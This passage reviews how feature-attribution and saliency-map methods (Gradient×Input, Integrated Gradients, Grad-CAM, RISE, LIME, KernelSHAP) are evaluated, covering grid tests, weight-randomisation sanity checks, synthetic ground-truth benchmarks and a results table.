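The scoring rule probably also lowers RISE's results. Suppose each mask keeps or hides whole photographs with probability one half, and the output is 1 when the relevant photograph is visible and 0 otherwise. RISE then gives relevant pixels a score of 1 and irrelevant pixels a score of 0.5. This ranks every relevant pixel above every irrelevant one, but $L_i$ is only $1/(1 + 3 \times 0.5) = 0.4$ because RISE doesn't score irrelevant pixels at zero.

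DiFull tests only whether a method avoids impossible attributions. It cannot show whether the scores within the right photograph are correct.

### Comparison at the same depth

On the ordinary grids, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients did poorly when they scored pixels. Positive scores were almost as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. Grad-CAM looked much better, but researchers usually apply it at the last convolutional layer, where it explains only the final classifier, while the other two methods had to explain the entire network.

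To compare methods fairly, Rao and colleagues divided each network into two parts, $f = f_{\text{explain}} \circ f_{\text{pre}}$, and applied every method to $f_{\text{explain}}$ alone, with the output of $f_{\text{pre}}$ as its input. Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients improved steadily with depth on all seven networks tested, and at the final layer they located the right photograph about as well as Grad-CAM. Occlusion also improved with depth, but RISE remained poor.

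To get this improvement, a gradient-based method needs an inner layer's activations and the derivatives with respect to them, and occlusion needs the ability to overwrite those activations. An interface that returned only input gradients would allow neither. Since occlusion improves too, the advantage seems to come from access to the inner layers, regardless of the family of methods used. The resulting maps are coarser, and they leave out everything the network did before that layer.

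Users with only input gradients can recover some of the benefit by blurring the map. On VGG19, pixel-level Integrated Gradients, blurred with a window 257 pixels wide, scored higher than Grad-CAM at the final layer. Each photograph in the grid is 224 pixels wide, so such a map can identify the right photograph but is of little use for locating what matters within it. Blurring did not help Gradient×Input on networks with batch normalisation, which recentres activations around zero.

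Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network using special rules, did best at every depth, but only with rules that favour positive contributions. Rao and colleagues show that rewriting the network in a suitable equivalent form can make the method give high scores to pixels that have no influence.

### Randomising the weights

An older kind of test checks only whether a map depends on what the model learned, without using features known to be relevant. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back toward the input, and compared the maps before and after. In a separate test, they trained networks on shuffled labels.

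The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially when the weights changed. Guided backpropagation hardly changed, and its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. The signed scores from Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients lost all correlation with the originals almost immediately, but the absolute scores stayed similar and the outline of the object remained visible. Both methods multiply by pixel values, so part of the picture shows through regardless of what the network has learned. The tests included no perturbation-based methods, so they don't compare the two families.

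Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of pictures can cause a method to fail a sanity check. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a correct map may highlight it for both a trained network and a random one. They therefore trained networks on pictures with two objects, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only one object determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the check on these pictures because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one. They conclude that the check may be too weak to distinguish between methods. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) also criticises this kind of test.

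Passing the randomisation check proves little. A method that used the weights only to seed a random-number generator would pass, because it would produce a new map for every network. Researchers still draw strong conclusions from the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found low similarity between maps before and after randomisation, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what its model sees.

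### Recent benchmarks and their definitions of the right answer

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses small networks whose weights are set by hand, so their behaviour is known in advance. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour, such as one feature cancelling another. In one test, a value of zero carries meaning, as a heart rate of zero would in a medical model. Gradient×Input always gives such a feature a score of zero, however much the output depends on it. The benchmark also revealed an implementation discrepancy in a popular attribution library.

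Even a researcher who knows a network's mechanism completely must decide how to share credit among its inputs. XAI-Units includes networks that compute a logical OR, along with the scores that a method should give. In the film-review function, "awful" and "dreadful" form an OR, and occlusion gives each word 0 while the Shapley value gives each 0.5. Setting the correct scores for an OR requires choosing between such rules, and the choice favours some methods.

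*AGOP-IxG* (2026) simulates tables with 20 features, most of them noise. For its non-linear data, it defines the correct scores as the derivatives of the true function multiplied by the inputs. This is Gradient×Input applied to the true function, so Gradient×Input should do well on any network that closely matches that function and its derivatives. The benchmark scores methods only on inputs that the network classifies correctly. This is a weak check that the network has learned the true function, because a network can classify an input correctly using a different rule.

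Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, measure the correct attribution scores on the trained network itself. One test uses silhouettes of artificial birds, and the correct score for a part such as the beak is the drop in output when that part is missing. The training images included birds with missing parts, so the network has seen images like these. Another test uses tabular data with three features, each ranging from 0 to 1, and the correct score for a feature is the change in output when that feature falls by 0.01.

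| Method | Access | Tables, overlap | Birds, overlap | Birds, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | gradient | 0.980 | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| Integrated Gradients | gradient | 0.642 | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| KernelSHAP | query | 0.601 | 0.342 | 0.848 |
| LIME | query | 0.560 | 0.293 | 0.932 |
| RISE | query | – | 0.343 | 0.573 |

Overlap measures how closely the scores match the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. AUC measures how well the scores separate relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones, where 0.5 is chance level.

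The plain gradient is nearly perfect on the tables largely because the correct score is defined as the change over a very small step, which is a finite-difference estimate of the derivative. If the correct score had been the effect of setting a feature to zero, occlusion with a zero baseline would have been perfect by definition. Measuring the correct score on the trained network removes doubt about what the network learned, but it reintroduces the circularity that planted answers were meant to avoid.

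On the bird images, the gradient-based methods have slightly better overlap, but LIME and KernelSHAP have much higher AUC. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the high AUC to the superpixels, which separate the bird from the background before either method queries the network. LIME and KernelSHAP therefore score well for locating the bird, even when they highlight the wrong part of it. KernelSHAP also used only 25 samples, against 1,500 for LIME, so its results are a poor guide to what perturbation-based methods can achieve.

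### From the right place to the right pattern

Even a perfect score on these tests shows only that a method found the right inputs. On BERT, the plain gradient found 99 per cent of the planted words in the ordered-pair test, but it highlights the same two words in either order, and reversing them reverses the label. From the highlights alone, a developer could not tell whether the model responds to the words' presence, distance or order. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that such scores don't show the model's logic or how inputs interact. They chose shortcuts made of particular words partly because people would struggle to recognise a positional rule from a dozen highlighted words.

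On images, both families of methods also return only a feature's location, so they cannot distinguish between different learned features in the same place. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and treats the shape's location as the correct answer. It assumes that the network relies on the shape, since the background does not predict the class. But a map that covers a triangle exactly would fit a network that detects corners, slanted edges or the whole outline.

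To distinguish between them, a researcher has to change only the pattern in the input. Swapping BERT's two planted words would show whether their order matters. Rounding the triangle's corners would test whether the network needs them. Both experiments require only query access, but the researcher must already suspect the pattern. To find out how BERT represents the order of the two words, the researcher would also need its activations, which its outputs and input gradients don't provide.
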